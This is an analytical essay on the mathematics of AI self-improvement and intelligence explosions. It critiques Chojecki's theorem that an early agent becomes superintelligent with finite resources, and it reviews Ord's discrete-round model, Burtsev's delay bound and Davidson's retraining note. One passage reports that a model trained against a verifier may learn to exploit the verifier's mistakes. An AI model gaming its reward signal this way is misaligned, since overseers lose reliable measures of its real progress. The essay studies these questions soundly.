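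For reinforcement learning, the position of the ceiling is the larger uncertainty. In Khatri and colleagues' long run, the model's pass rate quickly approached about 0.65, so its gap to a perfect score would never fall much below 0.35. Training choices can move the ceiling. In an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The ceiling is also hard to predict. When the team fitted a plain power law to the part of the run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the fit gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead gave 0.74.

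Some data may not show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Both fit the observed range almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. But under the logarithmic law, a pass rate would reach 1 after a finite amount of computing power, while under the S-shaped curve it never quite reaches its ceiling, wherever that lies. The good fits therefore leave open whether the gap closes with finite computing power, which a sublinear law is supposed to settle.

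The large values of β in the table also do not count against a sublinear law, because fitting a power-law learning curve always gives a β above 1. The curves do show that, with a fixed method, the gap in loss has closed very slowly over many orders of magnitude.

### When the method improves too

Recursive self-improvement changes the training method along the way. One way to include this is to replace computing power with effective computing power E, the amount that the original method would have needed for the same result. Suppose that the gap follows the learning curve c·E^(−α), and that self-improvement makes E grow according to dE/dR = kE^p. Then the gap exponent is

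β = 1 + (1 − p)/α.

With a fixed method, p is 0 and the formula reduces to 1 + 1/α. The gap law is linear if effective computing power grows exponentially, and sublinear only if p is above 1. In this model, therefore, a system reaches the ceiling with finite resources only if its effective computing power becomes infinite.

A better training method can help without changing α. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares five training algorithms. The best one saved computing power at every scale, but all five had nearly the same exponent at large scale. In the formula, such savings count as growth in E, and their effect on β depends on whether each round of savings makes the next one larger or easier to find.

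With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154, k = 1 and E starting at 1, a system using a fixed method needs about 110 billion units of resources to shrink its gap fiftyfold. If p is 0.9, which gives slower than exponential growth, the system needs 117 units. Exponential growth reduces this to 25 units and singular growth with p = 1.1 to 9, so nearly all of the reduction is possible without singular growth.

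## The theorem that finite resources lead to superintelligence

Chojecki applies a sublinear gap law to an agent's rate of self-improvement and concludes that an early general agent becomes superintelligent after using finite resources. Five further assumptions connect this rate to the agent's test scores and to calendar time.

### The index and the self-improvement coefficient

The Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale grades an agent on ten axes: Autonomy, Generality, Planning, Memory, Tool Economy, Self-Revision, Sociality, Embodiment, World-Model Fidelity and Economic Throughput. Autonomy, for instance, depends on how many actions the agent takes without interruption. Sociality depends on how much better several cooperating agents do than one agent with the same total budget. On each axis, 0 stands for a baseline such as a well-tuned single agent, and 1 for a reference target such as a team of experts.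 Results outside this range are clipped to 0 or 1.

The composite index C is a weighted geometric mean of the axes. Self-Revision has a weight of 1.5, the optional Embodiment axis has 0.5, and every other axis has 1. A geometric mean penalises uneven agents. If an agent without a body scores 0.1 on Planning and 0.9 on everything else, its index is 0.71, while an ordinary weighted average would be 0.82. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero.

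The self-improvement coefficient is the capability gained per unit of resources,

κ = dC/dR,

where R is the total spent so far. If an agent's index rises from 0.60 to 0.61 while it spends one unit, its κ is about 0.01. The theorem uses a normalised rate, n, which lies between 0 and 1. Chojecki suggests two ways to compute it, of which the simpler is

n = κ/(κ + h).

Here h is the value of κ at which n equals one half. If κ is nine times h, n is 0.9. Under either method, n reaches 1 only if κ is infinite.

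### Levels 3 to 5

Level 3 of the scale is "Baby AGI", level 4 is "Full AGI" and level 5 is superintelligence. The table gives the default thresholds for an agent without a body.

| Axis | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.75 | 0.90 | – |
| Generality | 0.50 | 0.90 | – |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.90 | – |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| Tool Economy | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |
| Self-Revision | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |
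| Sociality | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| World-Model Fidelity | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Economic Throughput | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Index C of an agent exactly on the thresholds | 0.60 | 0.79 | – |

The agent must also meet conditions, called gates, that concern change over time. At level 3, κ must be at least a published minimum, κ*, in several families of tasks. The agent must also find and install a new family of tools by itself, and its gains must vanish when the testers remove those tools. At level 4, it must also keep most of its index for a set number of days, without human repairs, while websites and software libraries change. Chojecki calls the tool requirement expansion closure and the upkeep requirement maintenance closure.

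Two of the level-5 gates use a rescaled index, for which one option is the surprisal, −ln(1 − C). Surprisal rises by the same amount whenever the gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor, so going from 0.50 to 0.75 counts as much as going from 0.90 to 0.95. Besides the thresholds in the table, level 5 requires that

- the agent outperforms expert teams in every family of tasks, by a margin of two standard errors, for example;
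- its improvement on the rescaled measure does not slow down in at least 80% of families, and slows only slightly in the rest;
- its innovation score, based on how many new tools and successful self-revisions it produces each month, is at least 0.8;
- its index is two fixed steps above its level-4 value on the rescaled measure.

The scale doesn't specify the size of each step. If each step halves the remaining gap to 1, two steps take an agent from 0.79 to 0.95. Moving from level 3 to level 5 then roughly means going from 0.60 to 0.95.

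### The six assumptions and the proof

The theorem concerns an agent that has already qualified for level 3 after using R₀ units of resources. It assumes the following.

1. Rate escape: for some a > 0 and some β between 0 and 1, dn/dR ≥ a(1 − n)^β at every R from R₀ onwards.
2. Minimum spending: the agent's spending rate never falls below some positive minimum.
3. Axis responsiveness: while any axis is below its threshold, it rises by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources.
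4. Persistent closures: the agent continues to pass the maintenance and expansion tests.
5. Continuing innovation: the agent keeps integrating new tools and revising itself successfully at a positive rate, "so expansion gates remain passable".
6. Growing margins: while the agent's lead over experts in any family is too small, that lead grows by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources.

The proof has two steps, and the first deals with the index. Rate escape is the gap law with 1 − n as the gap, so n reaches any chosen level below 1 after finite resources. From then on, κ is at least some positive number, and the surprisal rises at at least a fixed speed. For example, if h is 0.01 and the chosen level is 0.9, κ is at least 0.09. If the index is 0.60 or more, each unit of resources then adds at least 0.09/0.4 = 0.225 to the surprisal. Moving the index from 0.60 to 0.95 requires the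 surprisal to rise by ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08, which takes at most 9.2 more units of resources.

The second step deals with the other gates. An axis at x with threshold θ and minimum speed ρ crosses the threshold within (θ − x)/ρ units. If Planning is at 0.70 and gains at least 0.005 per unit, it reaches 0.90 within 40 units. The slowest axis determines how long the agent takes to cross all the thresholds. The closures and innovation hold by assumption, so the agent reaches level 4. Chojecki then repeats the argument with the level-5 thresholds, using the growing margins to show that the agent overtakes the experts. Because spending has a minimum rate, the agent uses the finite resources in finite time.

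### The growth exponent does no work

Chojecki describes the sublinear law as the essence of the result. But rate escape implies something much simpler. The right-hand side, a(1 − n)^β, is never negative, so n never falls. Since n rises and falls with κ, κ never falls either. If κ starts at some positive value κ₀ when the index is C₀, then

C(R) ≥ C₀ + κ₀(R − R₀),

and the index reaches any target C₁ below 1 within (C₁ − C₀)/κ₀ units. This is the bound for a fixed target with κ₀ as the minimum speed, and β does not appear in it. A starting κ of zero would only cause a short delay, because rate escape would immediately push it above zero.

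The exponent β doesn't change the number of units much. Suppose h, a and κ₀ are all 0.01 and rate escape holds with equality. The climb from 0.60 to 0.95 then takes 24.6 units with β = 1/2, 27.0 with β = 1 and 30.4 with β = 2. The theorem excludes β = 1 and β = 2, but the agent still reaches the target with both, and in fewer than the 35 units it would need if κ stayed at 0.01.

Whether β is below 1 matters only for whether n reaches 1, which would mean that κ had become infinite. Because 1/(1 − n) equals (κ + h)/h, the earlier conversion from a gap law to a power law gives κ + h a growth exponent of 2 − β. If β is below 1, this exponent is above 1, so the growth of κ is singular. The proof doesn't depend on the singularity, because it only requires n to reach some level below 1.

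The value of β also depends on how the tester normalises κ. If κ grows in proportion to the resources spent, the normalisation n = κ/(κ + h) gives β = 2. Chojecki's alternative, an S-shaped logistic curve, gives a β close to 1 for the same agent.

### The growth law cannot hold for good

An index with a ceiling of 1 cannot rise forever at or above a fixed positive rate. If it starts at 0.60 and κ is 0.01, it would pass 1 after at most 40 units. Chojecki assumes rate escape for every R from R₀ onwards, and minimum spending ensures that R grows without limit. No agent can satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem as written is only vacuously true.

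The first step of the proof also runs into the ceiling. In the example with β = 1/2, the agent would need 78 units to raise n to 0.9, the fast regime from which the proof measures the rest of the climb, but its index would already have passed 1 after 27 units.

The obvious repair is to require rate escape only until the agent reaches its target. An agent at 0.95 with a κ of 0.01 or more could continue at that speed for at most five units and would then have to slow down abruptly. That is possible, because an index that counts any result beyond the reference target as 1 can reach its ceiling at full speed, like the child's score on the word list. But the repaired assumption requires that the agent not slow down on the way to the target, and people who expect diminishing returns dispute this.

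### Constant and falling κ

To show how much this matters, the table gives the index of four agents that all start at 0.60 with a κ of 0.01. The first agent's κ stays constant. The second's falls in proportion to the remaining gap, which is the linear gap law. The third's falls as 0.01/(1 + R/20) and the fourth's as 0.01·e^(−R/20), where R now counts from the start of the climb.

| Resources used | Constant κ | κ proportional to the gap | κ = 0.01/(1 + R/20) | κ = 0.01·e^(−R/20) |
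|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.679 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.726 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| 95 | – | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.798 |
| Units needed to reach 0.95 | 35 | 83 | 95 | never |

The total gain is the area under the curve of κ against resources. With exponential decay, the whole area is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the agent's index never passes 0.80, however many resources it uses. With κ = 0.01/(1 + R/20), the gain is 0.2·ln(1 + R/20), which reaches the required 0.35 after about 95 units of resources.

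κ stays positive for all four agents, so even a permanently positive κ does not guarantee that an agent reaches level 5, or even level 4. Early measurements would barely distinguish the last two agents. After ten units their indices differ by about 0.002, although one goes on to 0.95 and the other stalls at 0.80.

### Assumed speeds

The axis responsiveness condition comes close to assuming the result. It requires every axis below its threshold to rise at some minimum speed or faster, and the proof concludes that every axis reaches its threshold. The growing margins condition does the same for the lead over experts. Someone who doubts that an agent can keep improving its planning from 0.70 to 0.90 gets no new reason to change their mind, because the argument assumes a minimum speed over exactly that range.

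For Generality, the assumption is false by definition. Generality is the share of task families in which the agent's average quality reaches a pass mark, so with 20 families it can be 0.50 or 0.55 but nothing in between. Its slope is zero while the agent improves within a family and undefined at the jump when the agent reaches the pass mark, so it never rises at a steady positive speed. A level-3 agent with a Generality of 0.50 violates the assumption as soon as the climb begins.

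The index jumps too, because it includes Generality. When Generality moves from 0.50 to 0.55, an index of 0.60 jumps to about 0.606, and κ is undefined at that point. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the same coefficient, defines it as a derivative "when it exists" and otherwise as a gain over a finite interval. That definition makes κ measurable, but for the theorem it is better to assume that the average quality in each family rises at or above a minimum speed until it reaches the pass mark. Every family then passes after finite resources, and Generality reaches 1.

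Self-Revision is harder to repair, because it rewards recent improvement. Its raw score adds up the gains from the agent's revisions of itself within a reporting period, after subtracting any change in an unmodified copy and discounting for human help. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds a new search index and its retrieval score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the unmodified copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the net gain is 0.04. The agent did 90% of the work itself, so the revision counts for 0.036. If a total of 0.10 per period earns full marks, the axis score is 0.36.

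To stay at the level-4 threshold of 0.60 under the same conditions, the agent would have to raise its test score by about 0.067 every period. Starting from 0.80, it would reach the maximum score in three periods. Self-Revision and the whole index would then fall to zero unless the testers supplied harder tests. The theorem assumes a fixed set of tests, so an agent with no room left to improve on them gets the lowest possible index.

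### Gates that do not follow from the assumptions

The level-5 gate on curvature requires that, in at least 80% of task families, improvement on the rescaled measure does not slow down. Rate escape implies this for the composite index, because if κ never falls, C rises at a steady or increasing speed and its surprisal accelerates. But the gate applies to each family separately, and none of the six assumptions restricts how improvement in a single family speeds up or slows down.

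Suppose that in most families the agent's shortfall halves over the first 20 units and takes another 40 to halve again. Its lead over the experts keeps growing, as the theorem assumes, but its improvement on the rescaled measure is slowing in those families. The composite index could still accelerate, for instance if the agent became much cheaper to run. The agent would then satisfy the assumptions about its rate, axes and margins but still fail the gate. Chojecki does not discuss curvature at level 5 in the proof, but states that, since the closures persist and innovation continues, "the remaining gates are satisfied as well".

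The same problem affects κ. Levels 3 and 4 require a minimum κ in separate families, while the theorem concerns the κ of the composite index. The ceiling also limits how long any family can meet that requirement. If κ* were 0.01, a family with a score of 0.90 could meet it for at most ten more units.

It also does not follow that the agent passes the innovation gate. The theorem assumes a positive rate of innovation, but the gate requires a score of at least 0.8. If each new tool or successful revision in a month adds 0.1 to the score, an agent that produces one of each has a positive rate but a score of only 0.2. The phrase "so expansion gates remain passable" might mean that the rate is always high enough, but then the theorem assumes that the agent passes this gate instead of proving it.

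### What is known about κ

Chojecki's paper contains a small simulation with invented numbers but no tests of real agents. In the simulation, a "Self-Improving" agent has a κ of 0.007 and an "Orchestrator", which directs a team of agents, has a κ of 0.012. The invented indices do not follow the paper's own formula. Two of the four agents score zero on Self-Revision, which should make their indices zero, but the paper lists them as 0.13 and 0.40. By the formula, the other two should have indices of about 0.43 and 0.54, not 0.47 and 0.59. The paper's listed limitations, such as noisy tests, hidden human help and agents tuned to particular websites, all concern measurement and do not include the assumption that κ does not fall.

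Two weeks later, Chojecki (2025) asked in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* what makes κ positive. The paper describes κ as near zero for standard language models, or as decaying because the models' own errors build up. By contrast, the program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go purely by playing against itself. Chojecki attributes the difference to verification, since the rules of Go determine the winner without error and open-ended tasks have no equivalent check.

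The paper divides self-improvement into a generator that proposes answers, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the model accordingly. Its main result, the variance inequality, states that a small update improves the true test score on average if

ρ > (ηL/2)·(ρ² + N_G + N_V).

Here ρ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with the true ones, η is the size of the update, and L limits how sharply the true score can curve. N_G and N_V are the noise from the generator and the verifier, relative to the square of the gradient. The gradient measures how steeply the true score changes as the model changes. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, ηL is 0.1 and both noise terms are 5. The right-hand side is then 0.5125, so the inequality fails and improvement is not guaranteed. Averaging four verifiers with independent errors reduces N_V to 1.25 and the right-hand side to 0.325, so improvement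 is guaranteed.

This gives a way to make κ positive, but it also suggests why κ might fall. As a model nears the best score it can reach, the gradient shrinks and both noise terms grow. Smaller updates can restore the guarantee, but each achieves less. When noise dominates, the largest gain the inequality can guarantee from one update is proportional to the fourth power of the gradient's size, so halving the gradient cuts that gain to a sixteenth.

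Agreement between the verifier and the true score can also deteriorate. A model trained to score well on a verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Chojecki models this as a steady decline in ρ, which is faster when updates are more aggressive. Once ρ falls too low, the inequality stops guaranteeing improvement until someone supplies new human data, a stronger teacher or a better verifier. The decline is a heuristic rather than a measured result, but it conflicts with the earlier theorem's assumption that κ never falls, unless the agent can renew its own verifier.

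Results from self-play in language models are consistent with this. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that when a model learns by solving problems it writes itself, training often becomes unsustainable and may collapse after early gains. The paper attributes this to problems that are less varied than they appear. Checks for variety that cover only the current batch miss problems repeated from earlier rounds, and a reworded problem can count as new even if it requires the same reasoning. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a study arguing that collapse is the default outcome if the model trains on badly filtered data or if its rewards stop reflecting reality.

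A higher score can also come from higher spending. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that drew four new rules from its own notes, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. With these rules, it scored 0.944 instead of 0.927 on the development tasks, but each run cost 2.02 times as much because the agent ran more experiments. The system accepts an increase of at most 1.5 times, so it rejected the new version. Both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could not show any benefit from the new rules.

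All of this evidence comes from individual agents and training runs. A research organisation may continue to make progress after a run stalls, because it can write a better verifier or collect new data. But the theorem is about an agent that improves by itself, and Chojecki's rules exclude human labels and repairs from the calculation of κ.

### A version of the theorem that holds

Chojecki acknowledges that the theorem is conditional, writing that the result follows from calculus "provided the stated conditions hold on the fixed battery" of tests. Chojecki is less careful when introducing the theorem as formal proof that, after a good enough baby AGI, "Superintelligence is a matter of time". The proof does not show that a level-3 agent satisfies the conditions.

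A much weaker condition is enough for the index, and the same paper supplies it. Chojecki defines an "escape velocity" as a minimum speed v for the rescaled index. With surprisal, an agent that maintains this speed gets from C₀ to C₁ within

ln((1 − C₀)/(1 − C₁))/v

units. An agent at 0.60 with a κ of 0.01 starts with a surprisal speed of 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. If it never drops below that speed, it reaches 0.95 within 83 units. Its κ may fall by a factor of eight on the way, to 0.00125. The condition can also hold forever without contradiction, since under the linear gap law the index approaches 1 but never passes it. Chojecki notes that rate escape implies an escape velocity on any range below the ceiling and is strictly stronger, so the theorem relies on the more demanding assumption when the weaker one would do.

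Most of the argument is sound with this change and with a minimum speed for quality in each family instead of a slope for Generality. The theorem would also have to assume separately that the requirements on κ in each family, on curvature and on innovation are met, and that the Self-Revision score stays high. It would then be valid but modest, because it would only add up the resources needed to meet a list of requirements, each of which the agent satisfies by assumption or approaches at an assumed minimum speed.

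Chojecki also intends the premises to be measurable, which is an advantage over most arguments about an intelligence explosion. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* proposes testing an agent, letting it use a fixed amount of resources, such as a billion tokens (chunks of text) of self-play, then testing it again and dividing the gain by the amount used. Two tests give only an average κ, so at least three are needed to see whether it is falling. The choice of tests need not undermine the measurement either. Chojecki (2025) proves in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* that if scores vary smoothly from one possible test to the next, a large enough finite selection can certify an agent's performance on all of them, within a known margin of error. A pass mark like the one in Generality does not meet this condition, since a tiny change in quality can flip a whole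 family from fail to pass.

But even perfect measurements at level 3 would describe only the range the agent had already crossed, while the theorem requires a minimum speed over the range ahead.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, December 2025) restated the scale without the theorem. The new index is a list of the agent's worst-case scores in each family, and κ is now a gain per unit of time, so an agent can raise it by using resources faster. The highest level, 4, requires high scores and a κ that stays above zero. An agent whose κ decays exponentially would always meet the condition on κ, even if its scores had almost stopped rising.

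## From resources to calendar time

On Chojecki's index, an agent with a constant κ of 0.01 would need 35 more units of resources to climb from 0.60 to 0.95 and become superintelligent. How long this takes depends on how fast the agent uses those units. If it uses resources at a rate s(t), it meets a requirement of ΔR when its total use, ∫ s(t) dt, reaches ΔR.

### What a minimum rate of spending guarantees

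If spending never falls below a positive minimum, s_min, the agent meets the requirement within ΔR/s_min. Chojecki's proof ends with this step.

Spending that merely stays above zero would not be enough. All four budgets in the table start at 2 units a month, and t is measured in months.

| Units spent per month | Total ever spent | Time to spend 35 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2·e^(t/12) | unlimited | 10.8 months |
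| 2 | unlimited | 17.5 months |
| 2/(1 + t/12) | unlimited | 39.6 months |
| 2/(1 + t/12)² | 24 units | never |

Under the last budget, the agent uses some resources every month forever, but the total never exceeds 24 units. With κ at 0.01, its index rises towards 0.84 without exceeding it.

The budget 2/(1 + t/12) has no positive minimum either, yet total spending under it eventually reaches any finite requirement. Chojecki's assumption of a positive minimum is therefore stronger than necessary. The time is finite as long as total spending eventually reaches the requirement. A laboratory that stops work for six months and then resumes also violates the assumption, although the pause delays the agent by only six months.

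Funders, however, may lose interest if the returns fall. An agent whose κ falls as 0.01/(1 + R/20) needs 95 units to reach 0.95, which takes 47.5 months at 2 units a month. If its funders cut the budget in proportion to κ, reaching 0.95 takes about 160 months. A weak growth law can therefore delay the agent in two ways, by raising the resources it needs and by discouraging the people who fund it.

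Success can have the opposite effect. Suppose that capability grows as A^0.8 per unit of resources, which is slower than exponential, and that spending rises in proportion to A^0.3 because better AI earns more money. Capability then grows in proportion to A^1.1 per unit of time, which would make it infinite in finite time. Growth can therefore accelerate in calendar time even as each unit of resources produces a smaller percentage gain in capability. But capability becomes infinite in this example only if spending does too, so finite resources still don't produce infinite capability.

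### Work that has to happen in order

Doubling the spending rate halves the time only if each unit achieves as much when spent quickly as when spent slowly. Chojecki's theorem assumes this, because it treats the index as a function of total resources alone. Under that assumption, 35 units would make an agent superintelligent even if it spent them all in one afternoon.

Some steps in research have to wait for others. A new model can't help design its successor until its training has finished, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Suppose a round of research takes four months at 2 units a month. One month goes to steps that must follow one another, and the other three go to work that any number of machines could share. With ten times the budget, the shared work takes 0.3 months and the round takes 1.3, so the laboratory spends ten times as fast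 but finishes only about three times as fast. The round can't take less than one month at any budget. Each round now uses 26 units instead of 8, because most of the machines sit idle during the sequential month, and κ falls by more than two thirds.

Work that people can share also suffers from crowding, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Ord explains that twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. A shortage of computing power would also slow research. More chips would relieve that shortage, but they would not shorten the sequential month.

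### Improvement in rounds

The growth laws considered so far are continuous, so each gain in capability raises the rate of improvement at once. Ord objects that feedback loops move in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker, the sound has to cross the room before it can be amplified again. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, usually too short to notice. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

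If Aₙ is capability after n rounds, the discrete version of a growth law is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the continuous law dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time. Over six rounds, the discrete law gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10.7 trillion. This growth is doubly exponential, but every value is finite. A faster-growing f would not change that, because each value is the starting level plus finitely many finite additions.

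To turn rounds into dates, Ord introduces the generation time, Tₙ, which is the calendar time that the nth round takes. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it is the average time from one birth, infection or fission to those that it causes. Round n ends at

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ,

and capability at any date is the level that the latest completed round has reached.

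Ord's singularity theorem states that capability in this model becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum of all the generation times is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition;
- Aₙ eventually exceeds every finite level, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If Aₙ stays below some limit, capability never exceeds that limit, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and Aₙ has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish by the date t_∞ = T₁ + T₂ + …, and capability passes every finite level by then.

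The generation times have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the sum is finite, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. Times of 1/n^1.01 shrink just quickly enough. The integral criterion sets a similar borderline for continuous growth laws, but here the borderline applies to the length of the rounds.

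The gain per round, by contrast, can stay constant or even shrink, provided that the gains add up to infinity. A vertical asymptote on a graph of capability against time requires an unbounded slope, and the slope is the gain per round divided by the time the round takes. Continuous equations give only this ratio, while the discrete model treats gain and time separately. In that model, finite gains per round produce an asymptote only if the time per round shrinks toward zero.

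### A singular process can be the slower one

Ord uses two extreme processes to show how sharply the theorem divides cases. In the first, the generation time is 1/n and each round multiplies capability by 2^A. In the second, the generation time is 1/n^1.01 and the nth round adds only 1/n to capability. The second process reaches infinite capability in finite time and the first does not, even though the first gains far more in each round.

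Putting dates on the two processes changes which one looks more dangerous. The one that multiplies never becomes infinite, but it is the greater worry for anyone concerned about a fixed threshold. Let both start at a capability of 1 and measure time in years. The multiplying process reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three rounds, and when its fourth round ends, after 25 months, its capability is a number with 620 digits. By then the singular process has gained about two points. It gains its tenth point in year 10 and its hundredth around year 64, and becomes infinite shortly after year 100.

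### Solomonoff's and Moravec's machines

In Solomonoff's example, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. This satisfies both conditions, because the generation times have a finite sum and speed grows without bound. Solomonoff used a continuous equation, but Ord notes that the example works equally well in discrete rounds because its generation times already shrink to zero.

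It depends on the demanding assumptions that AI labour is the only constraint on the next doubling and that each doubling takes the same amount of labour. In the chip industry, each doubling has historically taken more researchers and capital than the last. Factories also need time to produce a new generation of chips, especially if the manufacturing method is new.

Moravec refined the model by asking how much faster each generation of machines has to be for the total time to stay finite. According to Ord, he found that speeds need not grow exponentially. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, so it takes 2/n² years. All the generations together then take about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, it takes 2/n years and the total is infinite.

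Moravec eventually placed the borderline just above the product of n, ln n, ln(ln n) and so on, the same chain of logarithms that separates singular from non-singular growth laws. Progress below the borderline is slower but still fast. Machines become a million times faster after about 29 years if speeds grow in proportion to n, compared with 3.3 years if they grow as n².

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

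The doubling time of a round is its length divided by the number of capability doublings it contains. Forecasters like this measure because it combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves. A one-second round that doubles capability and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time.

Ord warns that this makes it a poor test for singular growth. Suppose that every round takes one month and that capability doubles once in the first month, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. Capability is finite at the end of every month, but the doubling time is one month, then half a month, then a quarter, the same proportions as Solomonoff's. A forecaster who added up these doubling times would wrongly predict infinite capability after two months, because the sum counts each doubling time once, when the half-month one applies to two doublings and the quarter-month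 one to four.

In Solomonoff's model, each shorter doubling time applies to a single doubling. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know how long each gain takes to feed back into the research that produces the next one. The observer can't read this directly from a curve of capability against time.

Overlapping the rounds does not get around the problem. Researchers can keep working on new methods while a model trains, so progress might look continuous. Ord covers this with a delayed equation,

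dA/dt = f(A(t − T)),

in which the present rate of improvement depends on capability T units of time ago. With a fixed delay, the rate over the next T units of time depends only on levels that the system has already reached. Those levels are finite, so the gain over that period is finite too, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Capability can become infinite in this model only if the delay itself shrinks to zero fast enough.

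### When rounds stop getting shorter

Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero, given the kinds of loop that improve AI. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, developing a better method of training models takes months, and adjusting the software around a model takes seconds. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that keeps rewriting the software around it without changing itself will probably run out of improvements. The slower loops may speed up a great deal, but each probably has a minimum time.

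A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time, but growth up to a fixed level may still be very fast. The table applies two different minimums to Solomonoff's example. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before until the doubling time reaches the minimum, where it stays. The last column assumes that AI gives no help and every doubling takes two years. All times are in years.

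| Gain in speed | No floor | Floor of one month | Floor of six months | Two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 4.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 20 |
| About a millionfold | 4.0 | 5.1 | 12 | 40 |
| About a trillionfold | 4.0 | 6.8 | 22 | 80 |
| Infinite | 4 | never | never | never |

With a floor of one month, there is no longer a singularity, but the thousandfold gain arrives only about four months later than it would without the floor. The floor makes much difference only if it is long or the target is distant.

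Ord expects such a floor to divide an explosion into phases:

0. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at its historical rate.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each round still improves capability by a constant factor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
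3. Capability approaches a limit of some kind and levels off.

Suppose each round improves capability by 50%, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum round length, capability would become infinite after ten years. With a minimum of one month, rounds stop getting shorter after 9.2 years, by which time capability has risen about 17,000-fold. Capability then grows about 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year. At ten years, the total gain is about 650,000-fold rather than infinite.

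The fast exponential phase depends on each round multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the rounds reached their minimum length. Ord finds the constant factor quite plausible but does not derive it, and diminishing returns could shrink it.

### A delay that throughput cannot remove

Burtsev reaches a related limit from a different model. Suppose a laboratory makes a small discovery it would not otherwise have made. The extra capability helps with later research, but that research is harder because the laboratory has moved further along. Burtsev's reproduction number, written q here, is the strength of the help divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If q is above 1, the extra capability grows.

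It takes time to do so, because an improvement has to pass through testing, training and deployment before it makes research more productive. Call this delay τ, and let c be the proportional rate at which research gets harder each year. Higher throughput raises c, since a laboratory that works faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, and it strengthens the feedback by the same factor. The extra gain then grows at the rate λ that solves

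λ + c = c·q·e^(−λτ).

With no delay, λ is c(q − 1), so a hundredfold increase in throughput makes the gain grow a hundred times as fast. With a delay of τ, λ never exceeds ln(q)/τ, however high the throughput, so the gain can multiply by q at most once per delay.

The table shows how long an extra gain takes to double when q is 2 and c is initially 1 per year.

| Throughput | No delay | Delay of six months |
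|---|---|---|
| Initial | 8.3 months | 15.6 months |
| Tenfold | 25 days | 7.1 months |
| Hundredfold | 2.5 days | 6.1 months |

Only a shorter delay or a higher q, not further spending, could bring the last figure below six months. Burtsev adds that coordination problems and limits on parallel work may slow a laboratory down before it gets close to this bound.

The bound applies to the growth of a small extra gain while q stays fixed, and it does not set a minimum time between two levels of capability. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, which assumes very strong feedback, the delay is six months throughout, yet the system goes from AGI to ASI in 0.45 years, or about five and a half months, compared with 72 years in the baseline. This is possible because research is already benefiting from large gains made over the preceding months when the system reaches AGI, and more of those gains take effect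 along the way. The scenario is not evidence that such strong feedback exists.

### Would retraining block an explosion?

The most concrete reason a round of self-improvement might be long is the time needed to train a new model. Tom Davidson examined this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which he wrote as a research note for Forethought in 2025 and describes as rough. At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and companies released new ones one to two years apart. If every gain has to wait for a new training run, progress might never accelerate.

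Davidson replies that developers can use part of their progress to train models faster. When a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, a company normally uses the freed computation to train a more capable model. It could instead reach the same result in half the time.

He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency has to double before the pace of progress doubles. His central estimate without retraining is about five doublings, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time, which requires one more doubling. This raises his central estimate from about five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, retraining raises the total to two, and so it slows the most explosive scenarios by far the most.

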